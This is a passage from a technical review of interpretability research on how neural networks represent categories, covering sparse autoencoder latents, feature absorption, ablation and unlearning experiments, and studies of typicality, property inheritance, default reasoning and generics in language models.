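| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | +1.5 | +1.25 |

Both directions perfectly separate the two plain statements, so fitting a probe to those statements alone gives no basis for choosing one direction over the other. If the probe weights each direction in proportion to the difference between the true and false averages, the weights are 1 and 1.5, which give the scores in the last column. The probe then classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If it is fitted to all four statements instead, true and false statements both average 0 on the reversing direction, so that direction gets no weight and the errors disappear.

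The reversing direction tracks whether the sentence would be true without the "not", which may be little more than how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated. Among plain statements, this cue always accompanies truth, whereas grass only usually accompanies horses, so adding a million more plain statements would not correct the probe. Testing on negated statements reveals the probe's reliance on this cue, but it would not reveal reliance on a cue that accompanies truth in both kinds of sentence, such as how widely people believe the claim.

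### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The design in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is typical. From the activations x, the encoder computes a coefficient for each latent k,

z_k = max(0, w_k·(x − b) + β_k),

where w_k, b and β_k are learned. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction d_k by its coefficient and adds up the results:

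x̂ = b + Σ z_k d_k.

A latent is active if its coefficient is above zero. Training minimises the average squared difference between x and x̂ (the reconstruction loss) plus a sparsity penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the coefficients. Every direction keeps a length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some other designs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of using a penalty. In the sparsest of Li's three main settings, about 76 of 3,072 latents were active at a time.

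Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one feature, such as feathers or flight, because a network that combines a few features at a time should be easiest to describe in terms of those features. But the loss depends only on reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients, so the latents that minimise it are not always the ones people would find natural.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one way this can go wrong, called feature absorption. Suppose a network represents "bird" by a direction f₁ and "penguin" by a direction f₂, both of length one and at right angles. For simplicity, let the activation for a robin be just f₁. The activation for a penguin is f₁ + f₂, since every penguin is also a bird.

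One would expect the autoencoder to learn a latent A with direction f₁, active for all birds, and a latent B with direction f₂, active only for penguins. Representing a penguin then requires a coefficient of 1 on each latent, so the coefficients sum to 2.

Another solution has a lower loss. If B's direction is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, B alone can reconstruct the penguin with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. A must then be inactive for penguins, which it is if its encoder weights are f₁ − f₂. Its coefficient is then 1 for a robin and 1 − 1 = 0 for a penguin.

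| | A for a robin | A for a penguin | B for a penguin | Total for a penguin | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Latent A then looks like a bird detector with an unexplained exception for penguins. The network's activation along f₁ is still 1 for the penguin, as it is for the robin, and a well-chosen linear probe would find it. The exception comes from the decomposition, but a researcher looking only at latent A might wrongly infer that the network doesn't recognise flightless birds.

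Ablation would compound the error. Deleting A removes f₁ from the robin but leaves the penguin untouched, so the network would stop recognising robins as birds but still recognise penguins. Deleting B removes both f₁ and f₂ from the penguin, so the network would seem to classify penguins as birds because of features specific to penguins.

Chanin and colleagues found the effect in real language models by studying the first letters of words. A latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S could fail to activate on a word such as "short", because a latent for that word carried the information instead. The members of a category on which a general latent fails to activate need not be atypical. If robins had their own direction and latent, that latent could absorb "bird" just as a penguin latent could.

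### Typicality and yellow shovels

If the only problem is that information moves from one latent to another, looking at all the active latents together might help. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sets of active latents with human judgements. They used words from classic psychology experiments, such as "hawk" and "penguin", that people had rated for how typical they were of their category. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", ran it through a language model, and recorded which latents were active at the word. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for at least one.

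Within most categories, ranking words by how many active latents they shared with the category name had a correlation of around zero with people's typicality ratings. If latents worked like the feature lists of the 1970s psychologists, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does. The researchers also grouped the words by their shared latents, and these groups matched the human categories no better than groups based on the original activations.

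The autoencoder may not be the cause of this. Similarities between sets of latents matched the model's own similarities more closely than people's, and Shani and colleagues had already found that the ordinary activations reflect typicality poorly. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but Bolik and colleagues report broadly consistent trends in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

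Their other experiment tests the autoencoder more directly. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel". Large enough autoencoders did behave this way on artificial data with known features. The researchers then built 200 sequences of phrases in which a noun gained up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They looked only at the latents active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the plain noun turned off when it had adjectives, and more adjectives turned off more latents.

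The losses were broadly the same in a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is designed to reduce absorption. This is evidence against absorption as the explanation, in which a latent for yellow shovels would take over from the one for shovels. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had computed the information even though the latent was now inactive. For around 80% of these, the encoder's value at the noun, before the cutoff at zero, was close to zero and not strongly negative, so the latents had mostly faded out, with little sign that the model was actively suppressing them.

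Some of the losses may have nothing to do with shovels. A latent could be active because the word directly follows "a", and stop being active when "yellow" comes between them. The count also gives barely active and strongly active latents equal weight. In autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active latents, each new one displaces an old one.

Testing a category without a typical feature requires a comparison with adjectives that have no bearing on category membership. Suppose a researcher records the latents that are active for "This is a bird" and finds that 30% of them are inactive for "This is a flightless bird". Without that comparison, the result is little evidence that losing flight weakens the category, because "yellow bird" might deactivate just as many.

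### A church without its tower

Deleting latents shows whether the network uses them, which a list of active latents cannot do. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18 that distinguished ten categories of photograph. To suppress a latent, Flovik reduced the network's final weights, multiplying each one by

max(0, 1 − α|c_j|),

where c_j is the latent's contribution to activation j, and α sets the strength. Suppressing the latent that was most active for churches lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine categories.

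This edit is precise, but it gives little evidence about which features the network needs. The layer feeds directly into the labels, so a latent that is active for churches and little else may represent the whole category, in which case removing it is much like removing the label.

A more informative latent responded to tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it left accuracy on churches largely unchanged but lowered accuracy on petrol pumps. Although towers are typical of churches, the network could do without this latent when classifying them, but it apparently needed the latent for some older, column-shaped pumps. Flovik suggests that the network can use other features of churches, such as stained glass. Suppressing the latents for those features, both alone and together with the tower latent, would test this.

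The edit also does more than remove one direction, because it weakens every final weight attached to an activation that the latent contributes to, whatever else that activation represents. It therefore resembles deleting a group of units, and a side effect may come from other information in those units. For example, suppressing the tower latent slightly improved accuracy on chain saws.

### Changing one concept and nothing else

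Editing only the latent that best tracks a concept may leave much of the network's information about that concept intact. For *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and examined autoencoders for two small language models. Most latents tracked only one of these four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

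Editing one latent can also change concepts other than the intended one. Mueller and colleagues took the latent most strongly correlated with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. They measured the effect on all four concepts with probes on the model's last layer, and found that the intended concept changed as expected but others did too. On average, the intended effect was 0.25 to 0.84 times the sum of the side effects, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. That sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "news", so at a ratio of 0.5, a typical side effect is about a quarter as large as the intended one.

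When the researchers changed two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the latents did not interfere with each other. But each latent affected several concepts. The correlations did not show this, because a latent can respond to only one concept in the input and still change several in the output. However, setting a latent to five times its normal maximum is extreme, and deleting it might have fewer side effects.

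### Latents that find a horse but cannot remove it cleanly

Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise, so researchers can see in the pictures what happens when they suppress a latent. Unlearning research aims to stop a model from drawing a certain thing, such as horses. Several methods identify the latents that are active where the horse is and push the activations in the opposite direction. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods.

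The latents located objects well, but suppressing them damaged the pictures. A vision-language model detected artefacts, such as grey blobs, in 43% to 61% of the pictures, compared with 1% to 2% without unlearning. For one method, 18 people judged a sample of pictures and found artefacts in 91% of them, while the vision-language model had detected them in only 40%.

The usual measure misses this problem because it counts unlearning as successful if a classifier no longer recognises the object, even if the classifier fails because the picture is ruined. Counting labels after deleting latents has the same weakness.

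Cassano and colleagues therefore used the latents only to find the object. They replaced the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture, which are values the model does produce. In the three cases where unlearning worked, the artefact rate fell to between 16% and 23%, and the classifier still failed to recognise the object in 85% to 94% of the pictures. In the fourth case, neither suppression nor replacement removed the object from more than 15% of the pictures.

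For one autoencoder, replacing only the positions that the latents marked as containing the object removed it 49% of the time. Replacing their immediate neighbours as well raised this to 85%, because the neighbouring positions also held information about the object.

These methods use strong negative multipliers to push latents past zero, whereas an ordinary ablation sets them to zero. At a medium strength, between 19% and 84% of the activation values fell outside their original range. Setting the latents to zero would be gentler, but in the examples Cassano and colleagues show, weaker suppression did not completely remove the horses.

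### The same ablation with another seed

The latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random seed used to train it. If deleting a latent reveals something about the network, an autoencoder trained from another seed should contain a latent whose deletion has the same effect. Li tested this on two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of network, layer and size, Li trained five autoencoders, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired each latent with one in every other autoencoder. Li chose the pairs so that the latents' directions agreed as closely as possible overall.

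Li deleted a latent, separately deleted its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. An ablation carries over if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change.

| Network and layer | Latents in each autoencoder | Pairs whose ablation carried over | Latents whose ablation carried over to all four other autoencoders |
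|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the pairs of latents, no ablation carried over, so the successes are not due to chance. But failures are common enough that a single autoencoder is weak evidence. At layer 6 of DINOv2, a researcher who deleted one latent and described the effect would usually have found no equivalent latent after retraining the autoencoder.

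Latents can point the same way and still have different effects because they may be active in different places. At the layer where the deletion happens, Li's measure of the difference between two latents is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ is the cosine between their coefficients across all positions in the pictures, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. If two latents have exactly the same direction and size (c = r = 1) but ρ is 0.6, the difference is 0.8, far above the limit of 0.25. Comparing directions alone would count them as the same latent.

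A latent in one autoencoder might also correspond to several in another. To check this, Li replaced the partner with the best weighted combination of all the latents in the other autoencoder. At layer 6 of DINOv2, this increased the number of successes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560, so such splitting explains few of the failures. The design of the autoencoders may explain more. Those for layer 6 had about 552 latents active at each position, which is not very sparse, and all the autoencoders learned from only 4,000 pictures.

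Flovik, by contrast, found that suppressing the church latent had a consistent effect across ten autoencoders. The two results are compatible because Flovik selected the latent most active for churches separately in each autoencoder and measured only accuracy, whereas Li paired latents by direction and compared the network's whole output. Researchers may therefore replicate the finding that some latent is necessary for recognising churches, even if that latent differs between autoencoders.

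Replication also doesn't show what a latent represents. Li tried to name the sampled latents after the objects they responded to, using outlines people drew around everyday objects of about 80 kinds. More than nine in ten of the latents received no name. Some of these may represent parts or textures, for which there were no outlines.

### What an essential set of latents would have to pass

If a set of latents is the essential part of a network's category "bird", it should be active for penguins and plucked hens as well as robins, and inactive for bats and empty nests. If it is inactive for penguins, a probe fitted to many kinds of birds and non-birds can help to show whether the network fails to represent penguins as birds or another latent has absorbed the category. The set should also stay active after irrelevant changes, such as making the bird yellow, and any drop in activation for flightless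 birds should be compared with the drop these changes cause.

Deleting the set should then stop the network from recognising any kind of bird, but not bats or chairs. To rule out general damage, researchers need to delete equally active, randomly chosen latents as a comparison and keep the remaining activations within their normal range. They also need to fit a new readout and check for self-repair. Autoencoders trained from other seeds should yield sets with the same effect.

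Even a set that passed all these tests would be essential only to the network's recognition of birds, and the features it represents might be merely typical of birds. To connect the set with an essential feature, researchers need cases where that feature is present without the typical ones, or the reverse. Photographs provide few such cases, but a sentence can state that an animal descends from birds and has neither feathers nor wings, so language models allow a test that image classifiers do not.

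## Typical and essential properties in language models

A researcher can remove flight from a bird in a text by writing that the bird cannot fly, and unlike an edited picture, the sentence looks no stranger than any other. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model keeps the category when the text says that a typical property is absent, and whether it treats some properties as essential rather than just typical. Most studies test this indirectly, by measuring how a model arranges words internally, whether it extends a property of birds to penguins, or how acceptable it rates sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs".

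### Category boundaries and typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of how good an example of its category each item is with the internal representations of more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The ratings come from three psychology studies of the 1970s and together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each word, the comparison uses the static embedding, which is the list of numbers a model looks up before any further processing, and the activations in each later layer.

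The study used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of compact groups, to find the models' own categories. It set the number of groups to the number of human categories and scored the agreement between the two, with 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word one fixed list of numbers, also came close to recent models. Much of the human grouping therefore seems to follow from which words occur near each other in text.

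The models' representations matched human ratings of typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a word and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", to test whether it was higher for more typical members. In the static embeddings, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was generally even lower in the layers that separated the categories best. Bolik and colleagues found correlations around zero using sparse autoencoder latents.

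A model can have information about typicality even when the correlation is low. The cosine gives equal weight to every direction, whereas a later layer can read out a few directions and ignore the rest. A probe fitted to typicality ratings might predict those ratings much better. The result describes how the words lie in relation to each other, not what the model would answer if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird.

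### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also scored categories by how efficiently they summarise their members. The score adds the information that a set of categories C keeps about the individual items X to the spread within the categories:

L = I(X; C) + β × D.

D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β, which they set to 1, is the weight given to this spread. For N items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the first term is

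I(X; C) = log₂N − (1/N) Σ nᵢ log₂nᵢ.

It is 0 bits if all N items share one category and log₂N bits if each has its own. A lower L is meant to indicate a better balance between having few categories and keeping each one tight.

In this invented example, four animals lie on a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5 and the trout at 6.

| Grouping | I(X; C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
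| Robin, sparrow and penguin; trout | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second grouping scores much better, although it puts the penguin with the trout. The k-means algorithm would choose this grouping because it favours groups with little spread.

The groups that k-means found in the models all had lower scores (L) than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour statistical compression, while people keep less compact categories that support flexible reasoning. But k-means is designed to reduce D and the human categories are not, so a lower L is roughly what one would expect from the method, whatever the models had learned. The choice of β also affects the comparison, since bits and squared distances have no common unit. The scores do show that a category can be useful without being compact, as with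 birds, which are spread out partly because they include penguins.

### From birds to penguins

In psychology, property inheritance is the passing of a property from a category to its members. If all birds have a certain hormone, for example, then penguins have it. In a 1998 experiment by Steven Sloman, however, people were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds. Sloman concluded that people might rely on similarity instead of a stored taxonomy, a hierarchy of categories and the kinds that belong to them.

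In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked, for example, whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not answer from knowledge of the property.

The questions covered 44 broad categories and 1,281 narrower ones. For each broad category, the researchers used equal numbers of members and non-members. Half of the non-members were the most similar to the category and half were the least similar. One similarity measure came from experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. By this measure, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would attribute the property to bees more readily than to penguins.

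The models mostly answered "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, but they were also more likely to answer "yes" when the similarity was high. On average, they favoured "yes" for members even when the similarity was low. Only Llama 3 favoured "yes" for similar non-members such as bees. When the two halves of a question mentioned different invented properties, the models usually answered "no", so they were not just answering "yes" whenever two nouns were related.

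The models' answers correlated with similarity at 0.59 to 0.68, much more strongly than Shani and colleagues found for typicality. However, these correlations include non-members as dissimilar as birds and cabinets, for which the expected answer is "no" whether judged by taxonomy or by similarity. The effect among members alone is more comparable to Sloman's result.

### Moving a judgement from one question to another

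Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the place where the models judge whether one thing is a kind of another. They started from a simple hypothesis: a model should answer "yes" if the second noun is a kind of the first and the property is the same in both halves of the question. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for activations that play the part of the first condition. It works as follows:

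1. Take a base question, such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are. The answer should be "no".
2. Take a source question, such as whether robins are daxable given that birds are. The answer should be "yes".
3. Run the model on both and record its activations at the same layer and word position.
4. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates, copy some of the source's coordinates into the base, and rotate back.
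5. Let the model finish answering the base question. If the copied coordinates carry the judgement "is a kind of", the answer should change to "yes".

In symbols, the new activations are

x′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ Rx_s + (1 − m) ⊙ Rx_b),

where x_s and x_b are the activations for the source and base questions, R is the rotation, Rᵀ undoes it, and m is 1 for each coordinate to copy and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts R and m until the model's answers fit the hypothesis as often as possible. The researchers then tried the result on new pairs of questions and counted how often the answer was the predicted one.

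The new values come from a real question, so they are more natural than zeros or averages. A method with so many adjustable numbers might still find a suitable rotation even if the model makes no such judgement. To check this, the researchers trained the method to make the models prefer "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and its accuracy was always lower than with the real answers. The method worked best around the end of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and between layers 10 and 20 in the larger Gemma model.

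To separate taxonomy from similarity, they also tested it on misleading pairs alone, in which either a member was unlike its category or a non-member resembled the category. The table gives the results for the similarity measure based on people's choices.

| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Intervention succeeds, all kinds of pair | Intervention succeeds, misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
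| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The intervention worked less well on misleading pairs, but still better than the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers trained the rotation only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, which taxonomy and similarity explain equally well, its accuracy also dropped substantially on misleading pairs. They conclude that the models use both taxonomy and similarity, and that the two are entangled in the activations responsible for the answer.

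There is good evidence that models use both category membership and similarity, but it is less certain that the two are inseparable, because an intervention that transfers a judgement also transfers any mistake in it. If a model wrongly denies that an unusual bird inherits the property, copying its activations into another question should produce a "no" there as well. The first two columns of figures are nearly equal, which is expected if the models' own errors limit the method. The models could still hold a cleaner record of membership elsewhere and combine it with similarity before answering.

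Inheriting a category's properties is also different from belonging to the category. Sloman's participants hesitated to give penguins the new property but did not doubt that penguins were birds. A model that shows the same pattern still classifies penguins as birds and is only less confident that they share other birds' properties.

### What an exception should cancel

Suppose a text says that birds fly, have feathers and lay eggs, but that penguins don't fly. If Tweety is a penguin, a reader should give up the conclusion that Tweety flies but still conclude that Tweety is a bird, has feathers and comes from a species that lays eggs. Logicians call this default reasoning, where a default is a conclusion that is reasonable to draw until further information overturns it.

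Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. One is the Penguin Principle, by which a statement about penguins overrides one about birds. In another, the premises are that dogs are hairy and have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog. The expected conclusion is that Fido is still hairy, because losing a leg doesn't affect a dog's fur.

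The correct answers come from experts in logic, not from experiments with people. People often hesitate to assume that an individual has one typical property after learning that it lacks another. A model that becomes less sure that Fido has fur would therefore be marked wrong, but it might be answering as many people do.

On 15 patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 96% to 97% of the time, and most GPT-4 versions were right 89% to 94% of the time. Accuracy was similar when invented words such as "zarpies" replaced the familiar categories, so it did not depend on facts about particular animals. The lower scores are harder to interpret because the expected answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%, close to the scores of Phi-2 and two versions of Llama 2.

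In another test, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models whether a conclusion was reasonable, then whether it followed deductively, meaning with certainty. "Birds fly" allows exceptions, so unlike "All birds fly", it does not guarantee that Tweety, a bird, flies. The table shows the models' average accuracy on two of the patterns, illustrated with birds.

| Pattern | Reasonable from "Birds fly"? (yes) | Certain from "Birds fly"? (no) | Certain from "All birds fly"? (yes) |
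|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 80.5% | 25.1% | 74.8% |
| Tweety doesn't fly, so Tweety isn't a bird | 80.3% | 34.5% | 69.3% |

The models usually accepted the conclusion in all three cases. They may have interpreted "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", treated a reasonable conclusion as certain, or simply tended to answer "yes".

In the second pattern, a missing typical property counts as evidence against membership. The experts accept this conclusion as long as nothing else is known about Tweety, just as the invented bird classifier at the start lowered its probability for "bird" when flight was visibly absent. But if a model misreads "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", it turns a typical property into an essential one, which implies that a penguin can't be a bird. None of the 20 patterns tests this directly with a question about whether an animal described as a flightless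 bird is still a bird.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering often made them worse. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although a few improved, including both versions of GPT-4o. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found four kinds of error:

- The model treats the general statement as universal, so that a single exception refutes it.
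- It demands certainty when the question asks only for a reasonable conclusion.
- It rejects a default because the property may not be common enough.
- Its steps are sensible, but its final answer contradicts them.

The first three errors involve the meaning of a statement such as "Birds fly", which doesn't claim that every bird flies or that a particular percentage do. Newer models may make these errors less often.

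### A painted raccoon and a remade coffeepot

None of these tests measures whether a model treats some properties as essential. The best-known test of this in people comes from Frank Keil's book *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). Keil told children about doctors who took a raccoon, dyed its fur black with a white stripe down the back, and put a sac of smelly liquid in its body. He showed them a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and asked what the animal was. In a parallel story, the doctors took a coffeepot, removed the handle, sealed the spout, cut an opening in the side and filled it with seed, so that it became a bird feeder.

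The youngest children, about five years old, tended to say that the animal was now a skunk. Older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. At every age, most children accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. So by about the age of ten, children think an animal can look different and still be the same kind of animal, but they judge what an object is by its appearance and use.

To give the same pattern of answers, a model has to do more than judge overall likeness, because likeness favours the new category in both stories. Early evidence suggested that this was difficult. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on questions about invented properties. Like people, GPT-4 judged a property of robins more likely to hold for all birds than a property of penguins, and it showed the same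 preference for typical examples among mammals and vehicles. GPT-3.5 did not show this preference in any of the three areas.

GPT-4 had more trouble when the answer depended on the kind of property. People judge chickens to be better evidence than tigers about a hawk's liver, but tigers to be better evidence about how a hawk gathers food. GPT-4 chose chickens both times. In all four examples where the property should have outweighed the animals' general similarity, it answered according to similarity. Han and colleagues gave each example only once and call such results "little more than anecdotal". Both models are also long out of date.

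Even if a newer model gave the expected answers to Keil's stories, that would prove little, because textbooks and articles have retold the raccoon story for decades and the model could have learned the answer from them. Han and colleagues raise the same problem about their own tests, since GPT-4's training data probably included the 1990 paper that described most of the effects they were testing for.

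### Eggs and radios

Another approach is to compare properties that are about equally common. Linguists call general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" generics. This one sounds true even though male ducks and ducklings don't lay eggs, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false even though most Canadians are. One explanation is that laying eggs is characteristic of ducks as a kind, whereas right-handedness is merely common among Canadians.

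Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested this explanation on twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026. They began with an earlier study by Ryu and colleagues, in which people had rated 64 generics that attribute a property to a category. People's acceptance of a sentence, on a scale from −3 to +3, approximately followed the rule

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC.

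P is prevalence, the percentage of category members that have the property. C is cue validity, rated in this study from −3 to +3 by how strongly the property points to the category. Raising C from 0 to 2 adds 2.2 points to the acceptance of a property that 5% of members have, but only 0.5 points if 90% have it. So people accept a rare property if it distinguishes the category well.

The models combined prevalence and cue validity in broadly the same way as people, but less clearly. For most of the larger and reasoning models, these two factors explained only 3% to 24% of the variation in acceptance, compared with 55% for people. When Abassy and colleagues added the models' ratings of how characteristic and how striking each property was, the figure rose to between 33% and 50%, with nearly all of the influence coming from the ratings of how characteristic it was.

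The main test of whether models distinguish characteristic properties from merely common ones compares two sets of twelve sentences. The first set covers properties thought to be characteristic, such as ducks laying eggs, and the second covers properties that are common but not thought to be characteristic, such as cars having radios. People estimated the average prevalence at 69% for the first set and 74% for the second. Seven of the twelve models nevertheless rated the first set as clearly more characteristic, by 0.8 to 3.4 points on the seven-point scale, and the two reasoning models had the largest gaps. The difference remained after adjusting for each model's own estimates of prevalence. The other five models showed no statistically significant difference, though two of them rated the second set as more characteristic, Llama 3.1 70B by 1.2 points.

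This is evidence that some models treat certain properties as more than just common, but it has two weaknesses. The sets differ only slightly in prevalence, so the models were not tested against a large difference. The question also included an explanation of the distinction, which was that a kind can be disposed to have a characteristic property "whether or not every member does".

A characteristic property need not be essential. Drakes never lay eggs but are still ducks, so a model could correctly call a drake a duck while rating laying eggs as highly characteristic of ducks. The study measured how well a property suits a general statement about ducks, and did not test whether an animal without that property would still be a duck.

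### Do models only repeat what people have written?

People have written a great deal about what makes an animal the kind it is, in biology books, philosophy and everyday remarks. A model that calls eggs characteristic of ducks may be repeating what they wrote. In one sense it must be, since all its knowledge of ducks comes from its training data. It is unclear whether it has stored many separate opinions or learned something general that it can apply to a new case.

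Invented words help to some extent, because a model can't have read that zarpies live in the ocean or that birds are daxable and has to work out the answer from the sentences it is given. But it could still have learned the form of the argument from examples in logic textbooks. A new version of Keil's story with an invented animal would have the same weakness, because the lesson that appearances can deceive is familiar.

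Abassy and colleagues also examined activations in six of the smaller models. They fitted the activations to the models' own ratings to find a direction for each factor, including how characteristic a property is. They then added each direction to the activations while the model judged whether a generic sentence was acceptable. Adding the "characteristic" direction at a standard strength raised acceptance in all six models, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Adding a random direction changed it by about 0.1 points or less.

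Such a direction might only encode a tendency to give higher numbers, because the models answered most of the questions on the same scale. The result for overreach (claiming more than the facts support) is evidence against this. A high number on that question is a criticism, and adding the overreach direction lowered acceptance in every model.

But the experiment doesn't show that the models normally use the "characteristic" direction. Adding the direction for how striking or dangerous a property is also raised acceptance, although the models' ordinary answers hardly depended on it. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the large addition with differences of the size that occurs between real sentences. In two of the six models, adding the "characteristic" direction had no more effect than adding the "striking" one. Even if the models normally use the "characteristic"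 direction, it might hold a summary of what people have written about each property.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by applying the intervention used by Rodriguez and colleagues to stories like Keil's. They could write pairs of stories about invented animals. In some pairs, the stories would differ only in the animal's parents, and in others only in its appearance. Researchers would then look for the activations that carry the animal's parentage and copy them from one story to another. If the model treats parentage as essential, this should change the category it gives and its answers about details that are not in the story, such as the animal's organs and what its young will look like. Copying the activations for appearance should change only its answers about how the animal looks.

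The activations would also have to work in stories that were not used to find them, with different animals and wording. If they worked only for raccoons and skunks, memorisation of the original story would be the more likely explanation. A further check could use objects, such as a coffeepot remade as a bird feeder. Copying the activations that represent its origin should leave the category unchanged, while copying those that represent its use should change it.
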